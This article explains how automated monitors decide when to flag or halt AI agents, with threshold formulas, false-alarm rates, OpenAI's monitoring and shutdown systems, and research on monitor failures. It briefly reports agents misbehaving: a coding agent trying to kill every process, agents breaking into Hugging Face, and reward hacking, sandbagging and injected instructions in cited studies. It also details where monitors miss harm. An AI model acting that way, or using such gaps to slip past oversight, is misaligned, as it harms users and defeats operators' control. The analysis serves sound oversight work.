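# When an automated monitor should halt an AI agent rather than flag it

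## What it means for a monitor to halt an agent

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that works through a task by taking actions. It runs commands, reads the results, edits files or sends requests to websites until it finishes the task or something stops it. A run is one such stretch of work, from the first instruction to the end. Some runs last a few minutes, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that act on their own over hours, days or even weeks.

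Companies that run AI agents use monitors, which are automated systems, often other AI models, that score an agent's actions or reasoning for signs of harm. When the score is high, a monitor can flag the agent by notifying a person while the agent keeps working, or it can halt the agent. The halt threshold is the score at which the monitor halts the agent. A very low threshold causes frequent unnecessary halts, while a very high one means the monitor halts an agent only after it has done damage, or never halts it.

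As an illustration, suppose a company's AI agents carry out 10,000 runs a day, each with 200 actions, and one run in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 2 million actions and, on average, one harmful run a day. A person who read one action every ten seconds for eight hours would read 2,880 of them, so the company would need almost 700 people to read every action and find about one harmful run a day.

### From what a monitor reads to a decision

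The most obvious thing for a monitor to read is the agent's actions, meaning its commands, file edits, and calls to outside services. An agent can harm the world only through its actions, so a monitor can hardly do without them. But the same command can be routine in one task and destructive in another, and the agent's written reasoning often shows which it is. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a plan to delete something can appear some time before the deletion. A monitor can also read internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it produces each piece of text. A small classifier, called a probe, can score those numbers with so little compute that it can run all the time.

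OpenAI combines all of these. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, its classifiers inspect activations at every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces, and pass possible concerns to automated investigators. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for problems such as data theft and destructive behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers in order: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. A system like this needs several thresholds to determine which cases each layer passes to the next, but only the score at which the agent stops is the halt threshold.

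Monitors also differ in how much of a run they review at once. Older safety controls mostly judged one action at a time. OpenAI found this inadequate for long runs, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. Its newer monitor reviews the whole trajectory, meaning everything the agent has done in the run so far.

Whatever it reads, the monitor outputs a score, and a rule compares that score with the threshold. Sometimes the score only ranks runs, so a run that scores 80 looks worse than one that scores 60. It can also be a probability of harm, in which case about three in ten of the runs that score 0.3 should turn out to be harmful. Calculating the threshold from how bad it is to stop too often and how bad it is to stop too late requires a probability. The halt threshold is one setting in a control protocol, which is a set of rules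 for running a model on the assumption that it might act against its operators.

### Flag, block, pause and permanent halt

OpenAI describes a small incident from its internal use in which a coding agent had many stuck search processes on the machine it was using, and every command it typed hung. The agent then issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill there. The command timed out and did nothing. Suppose instead that the machine was about to carry out the command, a colleague's overnight job was running under the same account, and a monitor had just given the command a high score.

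If the monitor raises a **flag**, it notifies a person or starts a further check, and the agent keeps running. The command goes through and kills the overnight job, and by the time an engineer reads the notice, the lost hours can't be recovered. A mistaken flag wastes only a few minutes of somebody's attention. The value of a correct flag depends on how likely somebody is to act on it before the harm is done, and here that chance is close to zero.

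A **block** refuses one command and lets the agent carry on. The overnight job survives, and the agent may well go on to kill the stuck processes one by one, as it should have done from the start. A mistaken block sets the agent back one step, and a person can reverse it by approving the command. AI assistants ordinarily use blocking, usually alongside a rule that sensitive actions need the user's approval. However, a block stops only one action, and the agent keeps running with whatever aim produced it. This is harmless if the agent was merely clumsy, but much less so if it has started doing something it shouldn't.

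A **pause** stops the whole run but keeps its state, including the files, the record of the work so far, and the place in the task. The engineer can then see the stuck processes, tell the agent to kill only those, and resume the run. OpenAI's trajectory monitor works roughly this way. It pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the monitor was wrong. A mistaken pause delays the work until someone responds, so a run paused at two in the morning loses seven hours if nobody looks until nine. During that time, a deadline can pass or a database change can be left half finished.

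A **permanent halt** ends the run with no option to resume it. The company can start the task again, but the agent has to repeat its work, which is a much bigger loss on the fourth day than after twenty minutes. A permanent halt makes sense when the saved state is the problem, for instance when the agent has read a malicious instruction on a web page and would follow it again on resuming. It would be hard to justify for an agent with some stuck processes.

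To **halt** an agent is to stop its whole run, either by pausing it or by ending it permanently. A mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken permanent halt, so a monitor can reasonably pause a run at a lower score than it would need to end it.

A pause is more disruptive when it covers many runs at once. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company paused its frontier models in research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then had to examine the workloads one by one. OpenAI reported that its security work as a whole, including the pause, caused great cost and delay to its research.

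### Hits, misses and the base rate

A monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches the threshold, whether the result is a flag or a halt. An alarm on a harmful run is a **hit**, and a harmful run without an alarm is a **miss**. An alarm on a harmless run is a **false alarm**. Nearly all runs are harmless and raise no alarm.

The **false-alarm rate** is the share of harmless units on which the monitor alarms. A reported rate should specify whether the unit is an action or a run, because 1% per action is far worse than 1% per run when each run has 200 actions. The **base rate** is the share of runs that are harmful before any monitoring, which is one in 10,000 in the example fleet.

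OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had earlier misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, but they missed the agent with the stuck processes when it tried to kill every process. The company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That seems fair for a command that timed out. It might have seemed less fair if the command had worked, and a monitor has to score a command before anyone knows whether it will work.

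Two further terms describe the effect of a halt rather than what the monitor detected. A **needless halt** stops a run that would have done no harm. A **late halt** comes after some or all of the harm is done, and no halt at all is the extreme case. A hit can still produce a late halt. For example, if the agent deletes the customer records at action 90 and the monitor alarms at action 150, the alarm is correct but too late to prevent the deletion.

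Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the monitor in the example fleet gives each run a single score out of 100. Scores follow a bell curve centered on 30 for harmless runs and 60 for harmful runs, both with a standard deviation of 10. Real scores are messier, but moving the threshold has much the same effect.

| Halt threshold | False-alarm rate, by run | Needless halts a day | Share of harmful runs caught | Harmful runs missed in 100 days |
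|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.9% | 1,586 | 97.7% | 2 |
| 50 | 2.3% | 227 | 84.1% | 16 |
| 60 | 0.13% | 13 | 50.0% | 50 |
| 70 | 0.003% | about one every three days | 15.9% | 84 |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 60 removes about 99% of the needless halts but lets half of the harmful runs through. No threshold eliminates both errors. Only a better monitor can reduce both at once, by separating the scores of harmful and harmless runs more widely.

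Most halts are needless because harmful runs are rare. At a threshold of 60, the monitor stops a harmful run every second day on average, and around 27 harmless runs for each harmful one. If one run in 100 were harmful, the same monitor at the same threshold would stop 50 harmful runs a day and about 13 harmless ones, so nearly four halts in five would be correct. A company that knows its monitor's false-alarm rate but not its base rate therefore can't tell how often a halt will be justified.

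OpenAI has had to make this tradeoff. The first version of its trajectory safeguards was deliberately conservative, and the company has since tuned the system to interrupt people less, in its words "without weakening the safeguards". That is possible if the monitor got better. If the company only raised the threshold, the system probably misses some cases it would have caught before. OpenAI published no rates for false halts or misses with the claim, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

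### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Agents now act faster than people can read flags about them. If an agent in the example fleet takes an action every ten seconds, it finishes its 200 actions in 33 minutes. Under the rule in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), the most severe automated alerts page researchers and security engineers, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is quick for a person who has to wake up, open a log and understand it, but the agent can take 180 of its 200 actions in that time. In the same post, OpenAI calls for safeguards that work at the agents' speed, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues as the end goal.

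OpenAI has told Congress much the same. In August, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, two Democrats in the House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI to ask about the July incident and the company's safeguards. OpenAI replied that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Casar's response of 2 September (Casar, 2026) dates OpenAI's letter to 31 August, though some reports date it to early September, when it became public. Casar called the answer insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released the logs of the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) pointed out that the process still relied on people at that time.

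"Shutdown" has a broader meaning in the AI Kill Switch Act, which lawmakers proposed after the incident and which was still pending in the House in September. The bill concerns government orders to a company about a whole model, whereas a halt threshold applies to one run and requires no order. The Office of Representative Lieu says the bill's measures depend on the severity of the threat and lists them as throttling a model's capabilities, limiting access to it, suspending its operations and shutting it down completely.

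Since the letter, OpenAI has built much of the machinery for halting an agent. Its November 2026 post *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The example agent would take three or four actions in that time. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the monitors connected to this system can either raise an alert or pause the task directly, depending on the risk. At least one event stops the work automatically, without a person's decision. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese site 日本時事新聞, this happens when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. A forbidden connection is a fairly easy trigger because it has either happened or it hasn't. Most of what a monitor scores is closer to the command that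 would have killed every process, where the evidence is partial and the 35 seconds begin only after a person decides to stop the agent or a score crosses a threshold.

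## Setting the threshold from the costs of a needless halt and a late one

When the evidence is partial, the amount needed to justify halting a run depends mainly on the loss from a needless halt, c, and the net saving from a timely one, L. L is the loss that a timely halt averts minus any loss the halt itself causes. Let p be the probability that the run will do harm if it continues, given everything the monitor has read so far.

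Compared with leaving the run alone, halting gains L with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p. It is worth doing when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

p > c/(c + L)

Suppose every halt wastes one unit of work, whether or not the run was harmful, and a harmful run that nobody stops does 1,000 units of damage. Then c = 1 and L = 999, so the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. A run that is 99.8% likely to be harmless still has a 0.2% chance of being harmful, which is above the threshold, so the company should stop it.

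Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general rule and notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The rule can also give a high threshold. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to allocating kidneys from deceased donors, where one kind of mistake is half as bad as the other, and gets a threshold of two-thirds.

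It's easy to get the inputs wrong, though. Elkan's example is the table of costs that came with a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. In it, refusing a bad borrower costs 0 and refusing a good one costs 1. But the bank's cash flow is the same after either refusal, so the two entries should match. The equivalent mistake with agents would be to count the work lost in a needless halt but not the work lost in a correct one. This hardly matters when the damage is 1,000 units, but if the damage were only two units, the mistake would lower the threshold from 50% to 33%.

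### How much evidence 0.1% requires

In the example fleet of 10,000 runs a day, one run in 10,000 is harmful, so p is 0.01% before the monitor has read anything. To raise p to 0.1%, the monitor needs evidence that is about ten times as likely to appear in a harmful run as in a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of about ten), because the odds of harm have to rise from 1:9,999 to 1:999.

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful runs and alarms on 2% of harmless ones. Its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 40, well above the minimum needed to justify a halt. On an average day it makes about 200 needless halts, which cost 200 units, and stops 0.8 harmful runs, which saves about 800. The company therefore saves about 600 units a day overall, even though only one halt in 250 is right. At these costs the monitor is working as it should, though an engineer who has to release 249 good runs for every bad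 one may well conclude that it is broken.

The same calculation puts the threshold at about 52.7 for the earlier monitor whose scores follow two bell curves, because the likelihood ratio reaches ten at that score. With this threshold, needless halts and missed harm together cost about 350 units a day, compared with about 510 at a threshold of 60. A threshold of 40 catches nearly every harmful run but costs about 1,610 units a day, more than the 999 that the company would lose with no monitor.

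The base rate matters as much as the costs do. *The More the Better?* (2026) compared single AI models with teams of them at finding defects in financial memos. Teams could catch more defects but raised more false alarms. At the memos' own defect rate, the extra catches offset the extra false alarms when a missed defect cost between 0.4 and 1.3 times as much as a false alarm. If only 1% to 5% of the entries had been defective, this break-even ratio would have been roughly 10 to 60 times higher.

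### Adding the flag as a third choice

A monitor can also flag the run. Say a flag costs r in somebody's attention, and that a flag on a harmful run leads someone to stop it in time with probability q, the response probability. Compared with leaving the run alone, a flag gains qpL and costs r, so it is worth raising when:

p > r/(qL)

Halting gains pL − (1 − p)c, as before. This exceeds the gain from a flag, qpL − r, when:

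p > (c − r)/(c + (1 − q)L)

Doctors have long used a similar model. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two threshold probabilities of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test only between them. Law schools sort applicants in a similar way, as Swets, Dawes and Monahan describe in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000). They presumptively admit applicants with high index scores and reject those with low ones, and a committee reads the files in between.

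The table below uses c = 1, L = 999 and r = 0.1, so a flag costs a tenth as much as a needless halt. The last three columns apply the thresholds to the example fleet and the bell-curve monitor.

| Response probability q | Flag when p exceeds | Halt when p exceeds | Flags on harmless runs a day | Needless halts a day | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.011% | 0.89% | 610 | 13 | 189 |
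| 0.5 | 0.020% | 0.18% | 350 | 69 | 303 |
| 0.1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0 | 117 | 348 |

The halt threshold falls by a factor of nine from the top row to the bottom, although the harm and the cost of a halt stay the same. If people nearly always respond in time, an automatic halt adds little to a flag and should be rare. If they respond one time in ten, flagging is never the best choice and the model reduces to the two-choice rule. This happens when q is about r/c (exactly, r/c + r/L). The cost of a flag is then a tenth that of a needless halt, but a flag also works only a tenth as often as a halt, so it has no advantage.

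The top row is probably too optimistic. Only about one flag in 1,400 in that row concerns a harmful run, and people who have read hundreds of pointless flags may respond to fewer than 90% of the real ones. In practice q depends on how many flags people see and how fast the agent works, but the model holds it fixed.

The model leaves out several other things:

- **Time.** It treats a halt as either timely or useless. Harm often builds up over a run, so L shrinks while the monitor waits for more evidence.
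- **Reviewers who stop good runs.** The model's reviewers only ever miss harm. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, allow for mistakes in both directions. They studied a classifier that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon and refers some days to an expert. Referring a fixed set of days improves accuracy only if the expert is right about those days more often than the classifier is. In their data the break-even accuracy was about 93%, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the system less accurate.
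- **Reviewers who adjust.** Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that the medical model leads to too little testing because it gives each test fixed error rates, when the best cutoff for many tests depends on how likely the disease already was. A fixed q probably undervalues flags in the same way, since a reviewer who knows that a run already looks bad can stop it on weaker evidence.
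- **Differences between runs.** The model uses a single c, but a company could set a separate one for each kind of halt and each stage of a task.

### Whether a halt needs a higher bar than a flag

In the model, halting should have a higher threshold than flagging whenever flagging is worth doing at all. People often advise this, but they don't specify how much higher the threshold should be, and they are wrong if they take the advice to mean that automatic halts should almost never be mistaken.

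In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor they built for SWE-agent, a system that tries to fix reported software problems. It raises an alarm when an agent keeps cycling through the same kinds of action. At the strictest setting, it raised no false alarms and caught 11.3% of the runs that went on to fail. They consider this setting suitable for automatic intervention, such as resetting the agent. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. They consider that suitable for alerting a person.

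The 86.4% is only slightly better than a monitor would achieve by flagging every run, because 84.3% of the runs failed. These figures imply that the looser setting raises an alarm on about 72% of the runs that would have succeeded. The strict setting raised no false alarms, but only about 63 of the roughly 400 test runs succeeded, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.6% of successful runs. In the example fleet, that would mean over 400 needless halts a day.

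Whether the advice is right for these coding runs depends on what a reset destroys. Cho and colleagues report four settings, and the strictest is the best of them for automatic halting only if a needless halt loses at least 15 times what stopping a failing run saves. That figure is rough because it rests on about six runs. The condition could be true if a reset throws away a nearly finished fix while a failing run wastes only some computing time. If the loss and the saving were equal, the halt threshold would be 50%. Every run starts out 84.3% likely to fail, which is already above that threshold, so it would be better not to give the agent these tasks at all.

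If the monitor had the same hit and false-alarm rates in the example fleet, where harm is rare and expensive, halting at the looser setting would stop about 7,200 good runs a day to save 851 units. Flagging at that setting would also lose money unless people responded to more than about 85% of the flags on harmful runs. The strict setting would save 113 units a day and, if it raises no false alarms, cost nothing. The advice to halt only at the strict setting is therefore right here too, but the reason is that repeated actions are weak evidence, and a monitor with better evidence should halt far more often.

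A company should set a high bar for halting when needless halts cause large losses, people respond to flags quickly, and most of the damage can be undone. If an agent can delete customer records in the minutes before anyone reads the flag, q is close to zero. The company should then halt the agent at about the same probability at which it would otherwise have flagged it, or even lower.

### The argument from catastrophic loss

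Some people would go much further and halt on any suspicion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some runs could end in a loss far greater than the value of any interrupted work.
2. Halting such a run in time would prevent the loss.
3. Any suspicious sign makes it more likely that a run is one of these.
4. So for any suspicious run, the expected loss from continuing is greater than the expected cost of a halt.
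5. So the monitor should halt on any suspicion.

The fourth premise doesn't follow from the first three, which are plausible, at least for agents with wide access. It also requires L to be large enough to outweigh the odds against harm. Suppose a weak sign doubles the probability of harm in the example fleet, from 0.01% to 0.02%. Halting on that sign is worthwhile only if L is more than about 5,000 times c. But if L is more than about 10,000 times c, every run is worth halting before it starts. Running the agents and halting them on a sign this weak therefore makes sense only if L is between those two figures, which is a fairly narrow range. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the general point that choosing a threshold requires the base rate as well as values.

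The case for halting on any suspicion, which two experiments appear to support, is weaker when harm is rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) tested an AI guard that either allows an agent's action or holds it until a person approves. The test counted allowing the worst actions as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the best policy under that weighting was to hold almost everything. But Turan chose 125 mostly difficult actions, and two-thirds of them did need approval or outright refusal. The same weighting justifies holding an action once the probability of harm passes about 2%. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, reaching that threshold takes evidence that is 200 times likelier when an action is harmful than when it is harmless.

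*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that AI overseers flagged more work as flawed when they were given a detailed record of how another model had done it. Their misses fell from 1.4% to 0% of the flawed work, but their false alarms rose from 39% to 60% of the correct work. With equal amounts of flawed and correct work, providing the record is worthwhile once a miss does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one item in 10,000 were flawed, a miss would have to do about 150,000 times as much harm.

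The argument is right, however, that the halt threshold should fall as the stakes rise. *Removable Defects* (2026) says the threshold has to move "toward paranoia" in such cases, and regards a system that doesn't allow this as badly built. For example, an agent that can write to a production database should have a lower halt threshold than one that can only edit a scratch folder.

**The size of the loss is unknown, and the worst cases may account for most of it.** The expected cost is proportional to L, so L should be the average loss. Suppose nine in ten harmful runs each cause a loss of 100 units and the tenth causes a loss of 9,090. The average is 999, but a company that had seen only the smaller losses would set its threshold at about 1% instead of 0.1%.

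A tenfold error in L is bad but not ruinous. With the bell-curve monitor, it moves the threshold by less than eight points out of 100. If the true L is 9,990 and the company uses 999, it loses about 1,100 extra units a day. If the values are reversed, it loses about 390, so a company that can't decide between the two should lean toward the larger value of L. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) suggests comparing monitors without settling on one value, by scoring them over the range of thresholds that the plausible costs allow. If the tail is so heavy that no meaningful average exists, the formula gives no usable answer. Restricting what the agent can reach would then help more than any choice of threshold, because it caps L.

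The model already counts 200 needless halts as 200 times the cost of one. The objection that needless halts add up is valid if each additional halt costs more than the last, for instance because paused runs queue for the same two engineers. The number of needless halts also grows if the monitor decides whether to halt at every action, since each decision could be wrong.

The harm done by an interruption varies a lot between agents. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) used a critic model that was very good at telling failing runs from successful ones. When the critic predicted failure, it undid the agent's last action and made the agent try again. On a set of research questions, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38%, while another's barely changed. These were interruptions rather than halts, but the results suggest measuring c separately for each agent.

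Probably the most serious practical problem is that scores are not calibrated probabilities. Vasudev and colleagues found that their critic's stated probabilities were off by 13 to 36 percentage points on average, depending on the agent. A standard correction still left average errors of 13 to 15 points, which are too large for a threshold of 0.1% to mean much.

Better ranking doesn't fix this. Yu and colleagues trained a model to predict the river classifier's errors. It ranked the risky days slightly better than the classifier's own confidence, yet decisions based on it cost 0.567 units a day, compared with 0.416 for decisions based on that confidence. The model had to estimate risks of around 1% from only 1,195 days of data.

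Part of the miscalibration is predictable. Developers often train monitors on far more harmful examples than real use contains, and Elkan gives a formula that corrects for the difference. If half the training runs were harmful and the monitor gives a run a 90% probability of harm, the likelihood ratio is 9. In the example fleet, the true probability is then 0.09%, slightly too low to justify a halt.

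When scores rank runs correctly but exaggerate the probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the equivalent cutoff from data. A company would do this by counting how often past runs at each score were harmful. This requires examples of harmful runs, but *Removable Defects* points out that a well-run system produces few labeled catastrophes, so the examples have to come from history, simulations or other agents' failures.

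**Operators switch off monitors that halt too often.** OpenAI did something milder when it tuned its monitor to interrupt people less. If L is 9,990, lowering the bell-curve monitor's threshold from 52.7 to 45 is worthwhile as long as the monitor stays on. The change raises the share of harmful runs caught from 77% to 93%, and needless halts from 117 to 668 a day. But the gain disappears if the extra halts make operators about 13 percentage points more likely to switch the monitor off.

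### A false-alarm budget instead of costs

Many teams avoid estimating L by limiting the false-alarm rate instead. For example, they might allow the monitor to halt at most 1% of harmless runs, then catch as many harmful runs as they can within that limit. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) restates, a threshold on the likelihood ratio misses the fewest harmful runs for a given false-alarm rate. Minimizing expected cost also leads to a threshold on the likelihood ratio, so the two approaches rank runs in the same order and differ only in where they set the threshold.

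The budget has the advantage of requiring neither L nor the base rate, and a company can work it out from how many paused runs its staff can check in a day. Swets and colleagues accept it where people can say that one false-alarm rate is tolerable and a higher one is not. They regard maximizing expected value as the more general goal. To do this, they set the likelihood ratio at the odds against the condition multiplied by the ratio of costs. In the example fleet that is 9,999 × 1/999, or about ten, as before.

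Manufacturers set the cutoffs for HIV tests when the tests were for screening donated blood, and left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, even though wrongly telling someone that they may have HIV does much more harm than throwing away a pint of good blood. The base rate also varied, from about 30 infected people per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Even if the harm from each kind of error had been the same in every group, the best cutoff would have ranged from a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 for the donors to about 1 for the clinic visitors.

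Inspecting aircraft wings for cracks is closer to the problem of halting agents. A missed crack can kill passengers, while a false alarm grounds a sound plane. Considered alone, this trade-off, which Swets and colleagues call "lives versus dollars", seems to favor alarming on slight evidence, but cracks are so rare that even a moderately strict threshold can produce more false alarms than anyone can handle. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them. False-alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%, so in effect each technician used their own threshold. Swets (1992) had already complained in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* that many practical fields didn't appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation.

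A budget also implies a value for L, even if nobody chose one. For the bell-curve monitor, a budget of 1% of harmless runs puts the threshold at about 53, which is right if a harmful run is as bad as 840 needless halts. A budget of 0.1% implies that it is as bad as only 85. The budget also stays the same when harm becomes more common. If the base rate rose to one run in 100, the 1% budget would let through 25 harmful runs a day, for a loss of about 25,000 units. Adjusting the threshold to the new rate would reduce the loss to about 3,500.

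A monitor's false-alarm rate can also exceed the limit its threshold was set to meet. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read an agent's internal activations. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave between 18.7% and 20% on new cases. Gao also calculates that certifying a threshold with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases for a limit of 5%. The same formula gives about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%, which is manageable because harmless runs are plentiful.

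A company could reasonably use both methods, setting the budget by how many halts its staff can handle and checking it against the cost rule. If its staff can clear only ten needless halts a day, it is running the bell-curve monitor as though a harmful run were no more than about 85 times as bad as a needless halt. If it believes a harmful run is closer to 1,000 times as bad, it needs more staff or a better monitor.

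## Counting false alarms by action, by run and by fleet

If staff can clear ten needless halts a day, the example fleet needs a monitor with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% of runs. A rate of 0.1% of actions would cause about 1,800 needless halts a day.

The difference arises because every action gives the monitor another chance to be wrong. If it alarms on a harmless action with probability p, it stays silent with probability 1 − p. If its errors on different actions are independent, it stays silent through all n actions of a run with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it halts a harmless run is therefore:

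1 − (1 − p)^n

With a false alarm rate of p = 0.1% per action and n = 200 actions per run, the monitor would needlessly halt 18.1% of runs. To hold needless halts to 2% of runs, or about 200 a day, it could alarm on only about one harmless action in 10,000.

In practice the errors are rarely independent. According to Gao, the rate by run is between p and np however the errors are related, which here means between 0.1% and 20%. Suppose the monitor alarms only during jobs like clearing out old databases, which make up 1% of harmless runs, and alarms on one in ten of their actions. The rate by action is still 0.1%, but the monitor halts only about 100 harmless runs a day, far fewer than 1,800. However, the people who clear out databases would hardly ever finish a run. A company can't calculate the rate by run from the rate by action, so it has to replay whole harmless runs and count how many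 contain at least one alarm.

A fixed threshold for each action also harms long runs most. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 8,640 actions in a day. If the monitor would wrongly halt the agent on one action in 10,000, and its errors are independent, the agent has a 58% chance of a needless halt that day, and it has more work to lose than an agent on a half-hour task.

A monitor can score units much smaller than an action. OpenAI's classifiers, for example, score every token. If each action took 500 tokens, a run in the example fleet would contain 100,000 of them. A classifier that could halt the agent by itself would then need a false-alarm rate of about one token in 5 million to keep mistaken halts within 2% of runs. OpenAI uses its classifiers only to decide what its automated investigators should examine. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*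 (2026) puts the computing power needed for this monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

Having investigators check the classifiers' alarms before the system halts a run reduces false alarms, because the two false-alarm rates multiply. If the classifiers alarm on 18% of harmless runs and the investigators wrongly confirm 1% of those alarms, the system halts 0.18% of harmless runs, or 18 a day in a fleet with 10,000 harmless runs a day. But the system also catches fewer harmful runs than the classifiers alone. If the classifiers catch 95% of harmful runs and the investigators confirm 90% of those, the system catches about 86%.

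### What published rates count

Some published figures are percentages of alarms rather than of actions or runs. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and dataset, and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% were on safe runs. The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate of harmful runs, so these figures do not mean that the false-alarm rate is around 50%. For the earlier monitor that catches 80% of harmful runs and alarms on 2% of harmless ones, that share is 99.6% in the example fleet but would be about 2% if half of all runs were harmful.

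Yan and colleagues also found that true and false alarms had similar scores, so raising the threshold would have removed both. They trained a model to put the most likely false alarms at the front of a reviewer's queue. Its ranking scored 0.64 (area under the precision-recall curve), compared with about 0.5 for a random order. The model helps, but reviewers would still have a lot to check.

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) counted false alarms by transcript, which is close to counting by run. They gave AI auditors agent transcripts that people had labeled for misbehavior. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score) and around 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability). In the example fleet, 5% would be 500 needless halts a day. With the figures used earlier, that might still be worth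 it, because catching 80% of harmful runs would save about 800 units a day. However, the auditors read transcripts of finished runs, which are too late to halt.

Monitors that have to decide during the run seem to do much worse. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) reports how many bad runs a monitor could stop while keeping needless stops within a set limit. With the limit at 20%, the best version that read only the agent's visible behavior detected about 44% of bad runs on each of two sets of web tasks. Hall and Thompson used different tasks, so the comparison is loose.

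### A good ranking with no catches

Researchers often summarize a monitor by its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gao tested whether monitors with a high AUROC also work at a fixed threshold.

Gao first trained each monitor, then used separate harmless cases to set two thresholds. These were meant to keep false alarms on new cases below 5% and 10%, with 95% confidence. The monitors read the model's activations, the visible text, or both. Gao used four sets of test cases, each with something different to predict:

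- **Models Under Pressure:** whether an input describes a high-stakes situation.
- **LASR:** whether a small model will refuse a request, judged before it writes anything.
- **AgentDojo:** whether an agent will carry out a malicious instruction that has just appeared in a tool's output.
- **ST-WebAgentBench:** whether an agent using customer-management software will fail its task.

The table gives results for the monitors that combined text and activations, plus one AgentDojo monitor that used only activations, averaged over the whole request.

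| Test set | AUROC | Caught, 5% setting | False alarms, 5% setting | Caught, 10% setting | False alarms, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, averaged activations | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

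The averaged-activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. This can happen because AUROC averages over all the harmless cases, while a strict threshold depends on the few that score highest. Suppose every harmful case scores 80, 92% of harmless cases score 30, and the other 8% score 90. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold low enough to catch a harmful case also flags at least 8% of the harmless ones, which exceeds the 5% limit.

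Part of the gap probably comes from a change of unit. The agent attempted each AgentDojo case up to ten times. The 0.92 comes from comparing single attempts, but the threshold applied to whole cases, so one alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case. The test also had only 38 unsafe cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance, so Gao labels it as having too little support. Two more cases would have made little difference, though, because the monitor caught none of the 38.

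Gao also recalculated the results with fewer attempts per case. At the 5% setting, the monitor that read text caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt each, 6 of 31 with three, 3 of 33 with five, and 2 of 38 with ten. With more attempts, a safe one is more likely to score high, so the threshold has to rise and fewer unsafe attempts reach it. The numbers are small and the set of cases changes with the number of attempts, but the share caught falls, as the formula predicts.

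At the 10% setting, the other AgentDojo monitors alarmed on 14 or 15 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (the 18.7% to 20.0% mentioned earlier). If the test cases had resembled the ones used to set the threshold, 14 or more alarms would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. False alarms can also come mostly from one kind of work. At the 5% setting, the text monitor's only two false alarms were on tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program, so its false alarm rate was 14.3% there and 2.7% overall.

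### Why 59 harmless cases are the minimum

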